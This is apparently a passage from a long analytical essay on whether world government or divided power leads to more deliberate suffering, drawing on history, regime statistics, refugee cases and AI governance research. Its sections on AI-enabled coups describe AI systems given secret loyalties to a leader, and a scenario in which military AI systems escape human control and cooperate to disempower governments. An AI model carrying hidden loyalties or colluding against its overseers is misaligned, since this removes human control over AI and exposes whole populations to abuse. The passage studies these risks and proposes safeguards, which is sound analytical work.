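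Deaths are also an incomplete measure of suffering. North Korea's government keeps millions of people in fear, but the comparison of regimes excludes it because it has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, below the minimum of 500,000. Death counts can also understate suffering under democracies. The United States held elections while permitting slavery until 1865, and a count of killings leaves out the whippings that enslaved people survived. Counting torture and imprisonment might therefore narrow the gap between regimes or widen it.

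Finally, all these governments existed in a world of many states. A world government would have no foreign army to overthrow it, but it would also have no rival states to fight, and rivalry between states was the main cause of the First World War, one of the ten worst episodes. We cannot tell from the record which difference would matter more. If having no foreign wars halved the number of people a regime killed each year, but having no foreign enemies let it last ten times as long, it would kill five times as many people in total.

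## Who ends up in charge?

Most of the calculations so far have given all rulers the same chance of being cruel, whether they govern a hundredth of the world or all of it. But people compete for power rather than receiving it by lottery, and some kinds of people want it more or are better at getting it. If whoever wins the whole world is more likely to be cruel than the rulers of separate states, unification raises expected suffering as well as variance. If people choose a world ruler unusually well, unification could lower expected suffering.

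### Do cruel people rise to the top?

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that cruel people often rise to power. They call people "malevolent" if they have very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others without moral concern), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits often come with an obsession with power or fame, and may also help people win it. The research they cite suggests that malevolent people may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders.

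The best-known dictators fit the description. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler had the executions of the 1944 assassination plotters filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film again and again.

Althaus and Baumann caution against reading too much into such cases, because historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good. Political instability or an extreme ideology could also explain both the atrocities and why such leaders were in office. Some autocrats, such as Marcus Aurelius and Gorbachev, used their power much more gently, which suggests that personality matters. But a list of examples can't show how common cruel rulers are.

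How people compete for power probably matters a good deal. Althaus and Baumann think revolutions help malevolent people to rise, while democracies plausibly favour more trustworthy leaders. Democracy is an imperfect filter, since many voters like strongmen. In one study they cite, experts rated politicians with autocratic tendencies higher on dark traits than the average politician, and many of these autocratic politicians had won majorities. A lottery or a hereditary monarchy would not filter candidates, so its rulers would be cruel about as often as anyone else. That could still be better than a fierce contest that the most ruthless person tends to win.

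### Power won by force

Most fanatics who have ruled a country came to power by leading a coup or revolution, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Lenin, Mao and the leaders of the Iranian Revolution all did so. Hitler became chancellor without a successful coup, but then used violence and terror to dismantle democracy.

The essay gives several reasons for this pattern. Fanatics want total victory and despise compromise, so they are more willing to try to seize power by violence. They are also more likely to succeed, because some are willing to die for the cause, they are loyal to one another while their opponents are often divided, and they will use terror where others hesitate. But ordinary ambition also motivates coups, and the essay accepts that fanatics and malevolent people might be only "somewhat more likely" to attempt them.

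Even modest advantages can matter, because they multiply. Suppose 1% of the people in a position to seize power are cruel, and that they are twice as likely as the others to try and two and a half times as likely to succeed if they do. Each cruel person is then five times as likely as each of the others to end up in power. With one cruel person for every 99 others, the chance that the winner is cruel is 5 / (5 + 99), or about 5%.

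The table compares this with other ways of choosing rulers. The 0.2% for a ruler chosen under a treaty is only an illustration, and harm is proportional to power.

| | Average share of power in cruel hands | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler, chosen by lottery | 1% | 10 |
| One ruler who seized power | 5% | 22 |
| One ruler chosen under a treaty | 0.2% | 4.5 |
| A hundred rulers, chosen by lottery | 1% | 1 |
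| A hundred rulers who all seized power | 5% | 2.2 |

If the lone ruler seized power and the hundred did not, expected suffering is five times as high under the lone ruler, so even someone who doesn't care about extremes would prefer division. With these figures, a united world would have lower expected suffering than a divided one only if the chance that it was united by force were below about one in six.

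As the last row of the table shows, many national rulers also took power by force. Division therefore has the better average only if the contest for the world is harsher than the contests for single countries. It probably would be, since a conqueror usually has to win one country before defeating others. If 1% of contenders were cruel, and they were one and a half times as likely as others to win each contest, 2.2% of those who had won two contests would be cruel, and 4.9% of those who had won four.

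That assumes ruthlessness is an advantage in every contest, which may not be true. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also describes how fanatics struggle to build coalitions, because they hate one another's ideologies and regard moderates as weak or corrupt. Hitler took power in Germany but then united most other great powers against him.

### Power won by agreement

Someone who cannot compromise is unlikely to unite the world by treaty. The governments that sign could also insist on limits before giving up their independence. This is the best reason to expect a world ruler to be better than average, but it applies mainly to the founders. Their successors would compete for the most powerful office in history, and that contest could attract the people the treaty was meant to keep out.

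The founders could require candidates to pass a test for malevolence. Current tests mostly rely on interviews and questionnaires, so a clever candidate can lie. Althaus and Baumann want tests that people cannot cheat, perhaps using brain scans to detect pleasure at the sight of pain. The most dangerous people may also have enough self-control to avoid a diagnosis or a criminal conviction.

Suppose a future test catches 90% of malevolent people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If 1% of candidates are malevolent, only about 0.1% of those who pass will be malevolent. But more than nine in ten of those who fail will not be malevolent either. The test also won't screen anyone who takes power in a coup, and a government could use it to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

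### Coups with AI

Anyone who seizes a country today needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, and either group can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, and they describe three ways in which it might happen:

- A head of state or other leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally.
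- Someone who helps to build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep after the army or government had adopted it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into other systems.

They propose safeguards to match these dangers. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Independent experts should check the systems for secret loyalties. Several groups should have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no small group can use them unobserved.

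AI would also change what kind of person wins. A plotter who needs no human followers does not have to persuade anyone or share the rewards, so an isolated sadist would have a better chance. But coups might also require less violence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that an AI-assisted coup could depend mostly on manipulation, which would attract people unwilling to order a massacre. The average plotter might then be less cruel, but there would be more plotters. If successful coups became four times as common while the share led by cruel people fell from 5% to 2%, cruel takeovers would still be 60% more common.

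In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a writer using the name nonplus estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it.

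These are largely gut estimates, and most such groups might not be cruel. If 5% of them were, the chance of a small, cruel group controlling the future would be a little over 1%. If only 1% were, the same share as among people chosen by lottery, the chance would be about 0.2%.

### One AI project or several?

Whether coups become easier may depend on how many organizations build the most advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do.

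A merger would remove the rivals most able to notice wrongdoing. Fewer outside experts would have the skill to find a secret loyalty, and the merged project could keep its best systems to itself because no competitor would be selling anything similar. It would also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

The case for a merger is that companies would no longer race one another and neglect safety. Thieves would also have fewer projects to target, though a single project would be more tempting. But China might respond by speeding up, and regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power, but is very uncertain.

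Forethought's later work is more favourable to a joint project, provided that several governments control it. *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. That project could disarm every other military and stop anyone else from catching up. Having many projects at the start would then offer little protection, because one of them would still win. The outcome would depend on who controlled the winner. If the winner were a company, its AI might obey the chief executive. If several governments shared control, the others could resist one that turned authoritarian.

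These conclusions are compatible, since the 2024 note is mainly about a project tied to one government. Together they suggest that the worst arrangement is a single project under a single leader, and that the choice between several projects and one shared project depends on how far ahead the leading project is likely to get. Cotra (2026) reviewed the field in June in *Could a company overpower nations?* and found the leading companies within a few months of one another, but warned that the company in front could still gain unprecedented power if AI began to improve much faster.

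Having several projects would also help less if their AI systems worked together. Cotra describes a scenario in which the systems running the American and Chinese militaries have escaped human control and cooperate to disempower both governments, even though their goals differ. Nobody would have chosen the resulting rulers, so we could infer little about how cruel they would be from the evidence about human dictators.

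### Sharing decisions inside a singleton

A singleton can have many rulers. If a hundred people governed the world by majority vote and each had an independent 1% chance of being cruel, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was cruel, just as with a hundred separate states. But a cruel member would have to persuade fifty others before doing anything. A cruel majority would be practically impossible, so expected suffering would be close to zero, compared with 1% of the maximum under either one ruler or a hundred separate ones.

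This happens because the members in the middle decide a yes-or-no vote, not those at the extremes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* applies the same idea to heads of government. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader is much less likely to want this than one picked at random. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting it, the chance that at least five did would be about 1 in 1,100.

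Majority rule becomes dangerous if most of the voters are cruel. If 60% of an assembly were cruel, they could impose their will on everyone, whereas in a divided world they would control only 60% of the territory. It therefore matters who gets a vote. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of being governed by a strongman or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a shared AI project. Limiting membership to democracies might therefore produce better decisions, but it would leave most of humanity without a vote.

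A faction could also gain power by creating new voters. Once AI made it possible to create digital citizens or raise children in artificial wombs, one person, one vote would give power to whichever group multiplied fastest. Forethought suggests giving each country a fixed share of the votes instead, though those shares would become less fair as real populations changed.

Requiring more than a simple majority protects people only if the starting rules are good. If the constitution already bans torture, a two-thirds requirement means that even an assembly that is 60% cruel cannot repeal the ban. If there is no ban, the same requirement lets a cruel third of the members stop one from passing. Giving everyone a veto is riskier still. With ten members and a 1% chance that each is cruel, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one can block a ban forever.

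Forethought's plan for an international project shows how much depends on these details. The project would have nine founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany. Major decisions, such as changing the limits on what the AI may do, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them. But most other decisions would need only a simple majority, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. It could make those decisions alone, so the median leader would no longer offer protection.

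Half of the computing power would also be on American territory, and a government that controlled the machines might ignore a vote it had lost. The plan tries to prevent this by giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches and dividing the encrypted AI model among them. Its author still sees the concentration of power as a serious risk and has become more hesitant about the idea since proposing it.

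A cruel minority can also gain power by bargaining. Suppose two large parties hold 48% and 47% of the seats and a cruel party holds the other 5%. Either large party can govern with the cruel party's support, and the cruel party might ask for control of the prisons in return. This is less dangerous than giving it 5% of the world to rule, where it would need nobody's permission, because a coalition partner can refuse the demand or later remove the party from government. But if the partner cared more about taxes than about prisoners, the cruel party might gain power over prisoners everywhere instead of in one territory. A constitutional ban on torture would help by making torture non-negotiable, as long as the courts enforced it.

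### More thrones to win

A divided world gives cruel people more offices to compete for, and some are much easier to win. Someone whom parties and newspapers would keep out of office in a stable democracy might win power in a country emerging from civil war. A hundred countries are unlikely to all be stable at once, so at least a few of these openings will usually exist.

Fanatics do not seem to have won many contests for power recently. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* roughly estimates that 6% to 12% of people hold fanatical views, but the three governments it considers clearly fanatical rule only about 2% of the world's population. The comparison is loose, because the first figure comes mostly from surveys about support for violence and the second counts only the clearest cases. It still suggests that most countries' ways of choosing leaders do not currently favour fanatics.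 Dividing the universe into equal shares for everyone would remove this filter, since people would become rulers without having to win power.

Taking over one country can also be a step toward taking over the rest. Suppose each of a hundred rulers has a 1% chance of being cruel, so on average one is. If a cruel ruler has a 1% chance of conquering the world, the chance that one does so is about 1%, the same as if one of the hundred had been picked at random to rule the world. Division protects against the worst outcome only if the other states can usually stop a conqueror. Nuclear weapons currently make that likely, but a large enough lead in AI might change that.

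## Can victims leave, and do outsiders rescue them?

States that resist a conqueror can also protect people who live under a cruel ruler, by taking them in or by overthrowing the ruler. Under a singleton, there are no other states to do either. This is one of the best reasons to think that dividing power lowers expected suffering as well as making outcomes less extreme. But both protections depend on other governments, which historically have often been willing to do very little.

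### Exit as a limit on rulers

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a failing organization can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Exit from a cruel state protects those who get out, and it gives a ruler who is losing taxpayers and soldiers a reason to treat the rest better. The economist Charles Tiebout had argued in 1956 that people who can move freely between towns will choose the one whose taxes and services suit them best.

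When victims can leave, harm can also grow faster than the cruel rulers' power. Suppose that cruel rulers hold a share x of the world, and that every victim can get out and apply to one state picked at random. The chance that this state is also cruel is x, so a share x of the victims find no refuge, and total harm is x × x, or x². A hundred independent rulers would then cause only about a fiftieth as much expected harm as one. If only half of the victims can get out, a hundred rulers would still cause only about half as much as one.

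A victim can escape only if four conditions hold at once. Victims need enough warning to leave before the arrests or killings begin. Their own government has to let them go, and another has to let them in. They also need enough money to travel and start again. If each condition held independently for 70% of victims, only 24% would escape.

Emigration can even help a dictator, because those who leave are often the people who would have protested most effectively. In 1980, Fidel Castro let about 125,000 Cubans sail to Florida, many from the port of Mariel. They escaped his government, but any opposition that remained in Cuba lost potential allies.

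### Medieval Jews and their protectors

Medieval Europe had many rulers, and some competed for Jewish settlers. In 1084, Bishop Rudiger of Speyer invited Jews to his town because he thought its glory "would be augmented a thousandfold". Anderson, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, describe a bargain that developed across much of the continent, in which rulers protected Jewish moneylenders from violence and taxed them heavily in return.

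The bargain held only while a ruler could resist a mob and preferred a yearly tax to seizing everything at once. If a community's property is worth five years of its taxes, a ruler who expects to rule for twenty years gains more by protecting the community than by robbing it, but the reverse is true if he expects to fall within two.

To test whether hard times broke the bargain, Anderson and colleagues collected records of 1,366 persecutions (821 expulsions and 545 pogroms) in 936 cities between 1100 and 1800. They compared the dates with summer temperatures reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and other sources. Cold summers damaged harvests, and since no ruler could influence the weather, a link between cold and persecution would suggest that economic hardship was a cause.

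A Jewish community had about a 2% chance of being persecuted in any five-year period, or about one in three over a century. If the previous five years had been about a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual, the five-year chance rose to between 3% and 3.5%.

The danger to Jews was greater where states were weak. Anderson and colleagues judged a state's strength by whether a region had its own government and how much of the territory that government controlled. The same fall in temperature raised the risk by about 0.75 percentage points under stronger states and 1.5 points under weaker ones. They found no evidence that legal limits on a ruler's power protected Jews.

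France in 1320 fits this pattern. The king had let Jews return in 1315, just as a run of disastrous harvests began. Bands of peasants known as the Pastoureaux, or shepherds, attacked royal castles and then Jewish communities across the south. The king protected Jews where he could, but the bands massacred them wherever his authority was weak.

A strong state did not protect Jews when its own ruler persecuted them. In 1492, Ferdinand and Isabella expelled the Jews from all of Spain with a single order. Many fled to Portugal, but its king soon agreed to expel them too so that he could marry a Spanish princess. In 1497 he forced most of them to convert. Refugees who reached the Ottoman Empire fared much better. The Spanish and Portuguese expulsions were so large that leaving them out roughly halves the estimated effect of cold weather. Strong central rule seems to have made local violence less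 likely but allowed rulers to persecute a whole country's Jews at once, much as the variance argument predicts.

After about 1600, cold weather no longer made persecution more likely. States had become stronger and markets better connected, but many Jews had also moved east by then, so it is hard to know how much of the change was due to better protection.

### Too many protectors?

The Black Death set off the worst wave of anti-Jewish violence in the period. On the night of Palm Sunday in 1348, as the plague arrived in Toulon, townsmen killed forty Jews and looted their homes. *The Shock of the Black Death* (Johnson and Koyama 2019) counts this attack among the first of the wave. Over the next two years, mobs attacked Jewish communities across much of Europe, often accusing them of poisoning wells.

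The Holy Roman Empire is a useful test of whether divided authority helped victims, because some of its Jewish communities answered to the emperor and others to local powers. *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms* (Finley and Koyama 2018) found that persecution was more intense in communities under archbishops, bishops and self-governing cities than in those under the emperor. The paper suggests that political fragmentation increased competition for the profits of Jewish moneylending, which left Jews more vulnerable in a crisis. An authority has less reason to protect a community if it may soon lose that community's taxes to a rival.

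The emperor did not reliably protect Jews either. In November 1349, Charles IV gave Nuremberg permission to tear down its Jewish quarter, and a few weeks later the townspeople killed more than 500 Jews there.

Jews had some protection where their neighbours needed them. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, found that the cities where the plague killed the most people were less likely to persecute Jews. They argue that a city in desperate trouble could not do without people whose work complemented everyone else's. In an earlier version of the study, Koyama and Jedwab also report fewer persecutions in cities where Jews played an important economic role.

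All this evidence compares stronger and weaker authorities in a continent that stayed divided. It suggests that living under a weak or contested authority is dangerous, but it cannot show whether Jews would have been safer if one emperor had ruled all of Europe. A world of states that each firmly control their own territory could avoid much of this danger and still leave people somewhere to go.

### Witch trials and rival churches

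Competition can also make cruelty a way of winning support. Between about 1520 and 1700, European courts tried at least 80,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, argue that Catholic and Protestant authorities used the trials to compete for followers. Most people believed in witches, so a church could advertise its power over the Devil by burning people accused of witchcraft.

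Leeson and Russ compiled records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries and of 424 battles in Europe's religious wars. They used the battles as a measure of how fiercely the churches were competing. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8% more people tried, or about 3% after allowing for lasting differences between countries. Battles in later decades did not predict earlier trials, which makes it less likely that some slower trend explains the link.

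The rivals also copied each other. At Christmas 1628, Protestants in the German town of Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches, pointing out that the Catholic cities of Bamberg and Würzburg were already doing so. Trials declined sharply after 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religion of each German territory and left the churches much less to compete for.

Spain, Italy and Portugal, where the Catholic Church had little competition, executed few witches, with only seven executed in Portugal. But Leeson and Russ point out that a church with a near-monopoly could destroy its challengers. It used inquisitions and crusades against heretics, which it could not do where Protestants had powerful protectors. The crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, according to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*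 (2025). Medieval death tolls are very uncertain, but that is about five times the roughly 40,000 people executed at the height of the witch trials. Religious competition therefore seems to have given churches a new reason to persecute witches while limiting the persecution of heretics, which was older and possibly deadlier.

Stronger central government might have restrained witch trials. Johnson and Koyama's *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France* (2014) compared 21 French regions between 1550 and 1700, using tax revenue per person to measure the state's strength. When this measure rose by one standard deviation in a region, the number of trials fell by about half. Twelve regions held trials between 1550 and 1609, but only three did after 1650.

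In their model, each trial makes people in neighbouring regions more afraid of witches, so they demand trials of their own. Local courts ignore this effect, but a central court takes it into account. If the strength of the effect is b, a number between 0 and 1, the central court tolerates 1 − b times as much bending of the rules of evidence as local courts. For example, if b is 0.4, it tolerates 40% less.

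Leeson and Russ, by contrast, found that state strength was unimportant compared with religious competition. Neither result is secure, because Leeson and Russ had tax figures for only 58 of their 233 combinations of country and decade, and Johnson and Koyama had only 63 observations. French taxes also rose most steeply after France's main religious wars had ended, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Both may be right, since a strong central court could resist local demands for trials even if rival churches provoked them, though it would help only if it were less cruel than the local courts.

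### When refuge worked

The flight of the Huguenots, France's Protestants, is one of the clearest cases of victims successfully leaving. In 1685, Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had given them limited toleration. He had already quartered soldiers in their homes to make them convert, and he now forbade ordinary Protestants to leave. Men his officials caught at the border could spend the rest of their lives rowing in the galleys.

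Between 150,000 and 200,000 of about 800,000 Huguenots escaped anyway. The Dutch Republic, England, the Swiss cities and several German states took them in. Within weeks of the king's order, Frederick William of Brandenburg invited them to his territory and promised them tax exemptions and building materials.

Conditions for leaving were unusually favourable, because the host countries were mostly Protestant, several were rivals of France, and many of the refugees were skilled craftsmen. Even so, about three-quarters of the Huguenots stayed. Those who left escaped persecution, but losing so many productive subjects did not persuade Louis to restore toleration, and France did not give Protestants legal recognition until 1787.

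### Leaving Nazi Germany

About 523,000 Jews lived in Germany when Hitler took power in January 1933. By September 1939, about 282,000 had left Germany and another 117,000 had left Austria, which Germany annexed in 1938. Roughly 95,000 of these emigrants went to the United States, 75,000 to Latin America, 60,000 to Palestine and 40,000 to Britain. More than 18,000 went to Shanghai, where they could land without a visa.

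For most of this time, the Nazi government wanted Jews to leave but also wanted their property. Wealthier emigrants had to pay a flight tax of 25%. By 1939, those who moved their remaining savings abroad through official channels lost about 96% of the value in the exchange. A family that paid the tax and then exchanged the rest kept about 3% of its wealth (75% × 4%). Losing their savings made it harder for emigrants to find a country to go to, because many governments turned away people who might need public support.

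In July 1938, representatives of 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss the refugees. Most expressed sympathy and explained why their countries could not take many more. Australia's delegate said his country had "no real racial problem" and did not want to import one. The Dominican Republic offered to take up to 100,000 people, but fewer than a thousand settled there.

The United States admitted at most 27,370 immigrants a year from Germany and Austria combined. By June 1939, about 310,000 people were on the waiting list, so those at the end faced a wait of more than eleven years. Yet American consulates had left most of the German places unfilled in the early years of Nazi rule, when leaving was easier. A bill in Congress to admit 20,000 refugee children outside the limit never came to a vote.

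In May 1939, the liner *St. Louis* reached Havana with 937 passengers, nearly all of them Jewish refugees. Cuba admitted 28 and the United States refused to take the others, so the ship returned to Europe. Britain accepted 288, and almost all of them survived the war. Another 620 went to France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which Germany invaded a year later, and 254 of them died in the Holocaust.

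More generous rules in host countries could have saved many more people. *The Refugee's Dilemma* (Buggle, Mayer and colleagues, 2023) uses individual migration histories to model how German Jews decided whether to leave. It estimates that if host countries had let refugees work after the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, Jewish emigration from Germany would have been 12% to 20% higher, and deaths 6% to 10% lower because the Nazis would have deported fewer people. These are estimates from a model, but the policy change is modest, since it would have affected only what refugees could do after they arrived. The paper also finds that people's social networks influenced whether they fled.

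Germany banned Jewish emigration in October 1941. About 163,000 Jews were still in the country, many of them elderly, and the Nazis murdered most of them.

Emigration therefore saved more than half of Germany's Jews, though many could take almost nothing with them. Under a Nazi world government, they would have had nowhere to go. But German Jews made up less than 3% of the roughly six million Jews whom the Nazis and their allies killed. Most of the victims lived in countries that Germany invaded or dominated, and many had little time to escape. Neighbouring states can also protect refugees only while they can defend themselves. Anne Frank's family left Frankfurt for Amsterdam soon after Hitler took power, and the Nazis caught them there after Germany occupied the Netherlands.

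### Closing the exit

A government that is losing its people can treat them better or stop them from leaving. Between 1949 and 1961, about 2.7 million people left East Germany, a country of roughly 18 million, and many were young and well educated. In August 1961, the government built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving. At least 140 people died at the Wall over the next 28 years, most of them shot by border guards while trying to escape.

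West Germany bought the freedom of more than 30,000 East German political prisoners, but the payments may have given East Germany a reason to keep arresting people.

The exit reopened in 1989, when Hungary stopped guarding its border with Austria and thousands of East Germans left that way. Hirschman later argued that exit and voice had strengthened each other. The departures showed how weak the East German government was, and crowds who wanted to stay and change the country began to march. The Wall opened that November. All this depended on Hungary's decision to open its border, and under a singleton there would be no foreign government to make that decision.

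North Korea stops people from leaving much more thoroughly. About 34,000 North Koreans have reached South Korea since the country's division, little more than one for every thousand people living in the North today. Most of them had to travel through China, which treats North Koreans as illegal migrants and sends many back to face prison or worse. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the regime also restricts movement inside the country. South Korea will accept almost anyone who arrives, so the obstacle is getting there.

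A world government might make it easier to move. Somin considers the loss of exit one of its main dangers, but he concedes in his Cato Institute essay that it could remove the barriers countries now put up against migrants. People could then leave a cruel province for a kinder one, provided the central government kept internal borders open and let provinces protect the people who arrived. In the United States, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free states to help return people who had escaped slavery, so many of them went on to Canada, where American law did not apply.

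### Who comes to the rescue?

Most victims never manage to leave, so their best hope may be a foreign army. Outsiders have overthrown several of the most cruel regimes of the last century, but usually because those regimes had attacked them.

| Regime | What led outsiders to act | When the regime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | It invaded much of Europe | After 12 years |
| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | It attacked Vietnam | After less than 4 years |
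| Idi Amin, Uganda | It invaded Tanzania | After 8 years |
| Rwanda's government in 1994 | No foreign army stopped the genocide | About 100 days into the genocide, when rebels won |
| North Korea | Nobody has tried to overthrow it since the Korean War | Still in power after more than 75 years |

The Allies fought to defeat Germany, and they liberated the camps at the end of the war. By then the Nazis had killed most of the Jews in the countries they controlled. A foreign power can end a regime but still be too late to save most of its victims.

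The Khmer Rouge killed between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people through execution, overwork and starvation. Vietnam invaded in December 1978, after repeated Khmer Rouge attacks on Vietnamese villages, and took the capital within two weeks. China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, partly in retaliation, and the United Nations let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat for years. Rivalry between states gave Vietnam a reason to overthrow the Khmer Rouge and other governments a reason to support them afterwards.

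Tanzania invaded Uganda after Idi Amin's troops occupied Tanzanian territory, and drove Amin from the capital in April 1979. Estimates of the number killed under Amin range from about 100,000 to 500,000. The rescue did not bring lasting safety, because Milton Obote returned to power in 1980 and his army may have killed as many civilians in the civil war that followed.

Outside powers have sometimes intervened without being attacked first. In 2011, NATO's air campaign in Libya helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi after he had threatened to crush an uprising. Refugees can also give a neighbour a reason to act. In 1971, Pakistan's army carried out mass killings in what is now Bangladesh, and about ten million people fled to India. India armed the resistance and defeated Pakistan in a two-week war that December.

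In 1994, Rwanda's government and allied militias killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. The United Nations had roughly 2,500 peacekeepers there when the killing began. After Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, the Security Council voted to reduce the force to 270. Even a determined rescue might have come too late for most victims. The political scientist Alan Kuperman estimated that a large American intervention, ordered once a genocide was clearly under way, could have saved at most about 125,000 people.

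The genocide ended when the Rwandan Patriotic Front defeated the government. Many of its fighters were Tutsi refugees from earlier massacres, or refugees' children, who had grown up in Uganda. If their families had had no country to flee to, that army would probably not have existed. But its invasion in 1990 had started the civil war that extremists used to turn people against the Tutsi, and its soldiers killed thousands of civilians.

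Even unreliable rescue can matter if it shortens a regime's life. A cruel regime with a 2% chance each year of falling to its own people will last 50 years on average. If foreign powers add another 5% each year, the average drops to about 14 years, so total harm falls by more than two-thirds. A singleton faces no foreign powers, so its chance of falling stays at 2%. The calculation leaves out deaths in the wars that outsiders fight, and there can be very many.

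### Regimes that nobody can reach

All this assumes that outsiders could win with losses they would accept. Suppose a government values a foreigner's life at a hundredth of a citizen's. It would then accept up to 10,000 deaths among its own citizens to save a million foreigners. If the cruel regime gets a nuclear weapon, and invading carries a 5% chance of losing a city of a million people, the expected loss is 50,000 deaths, so the government stays out.

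Cruel rulers can see this too. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and lost power eight years later. North Korea, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, has cited Libya as a reason to keep its arsenal.

Nuclear weapons protect a regime by making an attack too dangerous. Defences could also become so strong that an attack would fail. Forethought calls a situation in which holding territory is much easier than conquering it "defense-dominance". Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage only until somebody invented a way to overcome them. Once people have discovered every important technology, there might be no such invention left to make. If star systems are very easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

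Strong defences would protect refuges as well as tyrannies. If the Netherlands and France had been impossible to conquer in 1940, Jews who had fled there would have been much safer. Strong defences would also stop one cruel ruler from taking over the world. But victims who could not leave a tyranny would be trapped in it permanently, so whether strong defences are worthwhile depends heavily on whether people can leave.

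Distance similarly protects both persecutors and refugees. An army that needed a century to reach another star could not stop a massacre there, but a persecutor would find it equally hard to pursue refugees. However, few victims could leave a planet secretly if the ruler owned all the ships.

A regime that is safe from outsiders could still be overthrown by its own people. The AI enforcers that might entrench a world government could also entrench the regime of a single country. MacAskill writes for Forethought that such a country could lock in its regime permanently if it could also keep its share of global power.

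The regime could make itself permanent in stages. MacAskill describes rulers who secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another twenty, and then for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, and keeps halving after that. The regime then has about an 81% chance of never falling. With a steady 10% risk every decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be less than 1 in 30,000.

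### Victims who live on a ruler's computers

Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, would have even less protection if they could suffer. A human can at least try to walk across a border, but a digital mind on its owner's hardware could not move unless someone copied it elsewhere, and the owner could disconnect the machine from every network.

Copying a digital mind to a safe country would not necessarily rescue it, because the original would still be on the owner's machine, however many copies escaped. The owner could also make new victims at any time, so even a country that everyone had fled could contain a great deal of suffering.

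Speed would also make digital minds harder to rescue. If a digital mind ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain, it would experience more than 80 years in the time an army took to arrive a month later. Outsiders might also never learn that anyone needed rescuing, since a building full of computers looks much the same whatever the computers are running.

To protect these minds, outsiders would need a right to inspect the computers before anything went wrong. MacAskill suggests that advanced AI could make treaties permanently binding, if both countries built all their military and police systems to obey the treaty and each could verify that the other had. He mainly means treaties that prevent war or economic conflict, but countries could use the same method to guarantee inspections and a right to leave. Ordinary governments might accept this in exchange for the same guarantee from their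 rivals. A cruel ruler whom nobody could attack would have much less reason to sign, so other countries would have to get the agreement while they could still apply pressure.

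## Would rivals threaten to create suffering?

Humane governments can press a cruel one to sign a treaty, but a ruthless government can also press humane ones by threatening to torture people unless it gets what it wants. It may have no other reason to torture them. The threat works only because another power would concede a great deal to prevent the torture, so the danger requires at least two powers. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* counts such threats among the important causes of deliberate suffering on a vast scale. A threatener has reason to choose whatever its target most abhors, so a power that cares deeply about suffering gives others a reason to threaten suffering.

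### Threats and trades

A trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never met, whereas a threat leaves the target worse off. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob hands over resources for a purpose he considers worthless. Whether he complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

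The difference between a threat and a trade depends on what Alice would have done if Bob had nothing to offer. Suppose Alice runs a cruel farm that earns 3 units a year, and Bob pays her 5 to close it. That is a trade, because the farm would have existed anyway. If the farm instead loses 3 units a year and Alice runs it only so that Bob will pay her to close it, she is making a threat. An outsider would have to see the accounts to know the difference, and Alice has an incentive to falsify them. The distinction would be even harder to draw if an agent changed its own preferences to value suffering, because it really would lose something by stopping.

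### Why a target might believe a threat

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on how powerful AI systems might fail to cooperate, models a threat with the following payoffs.

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | Target loses 5, threatener gains 5 | Nothing changes |
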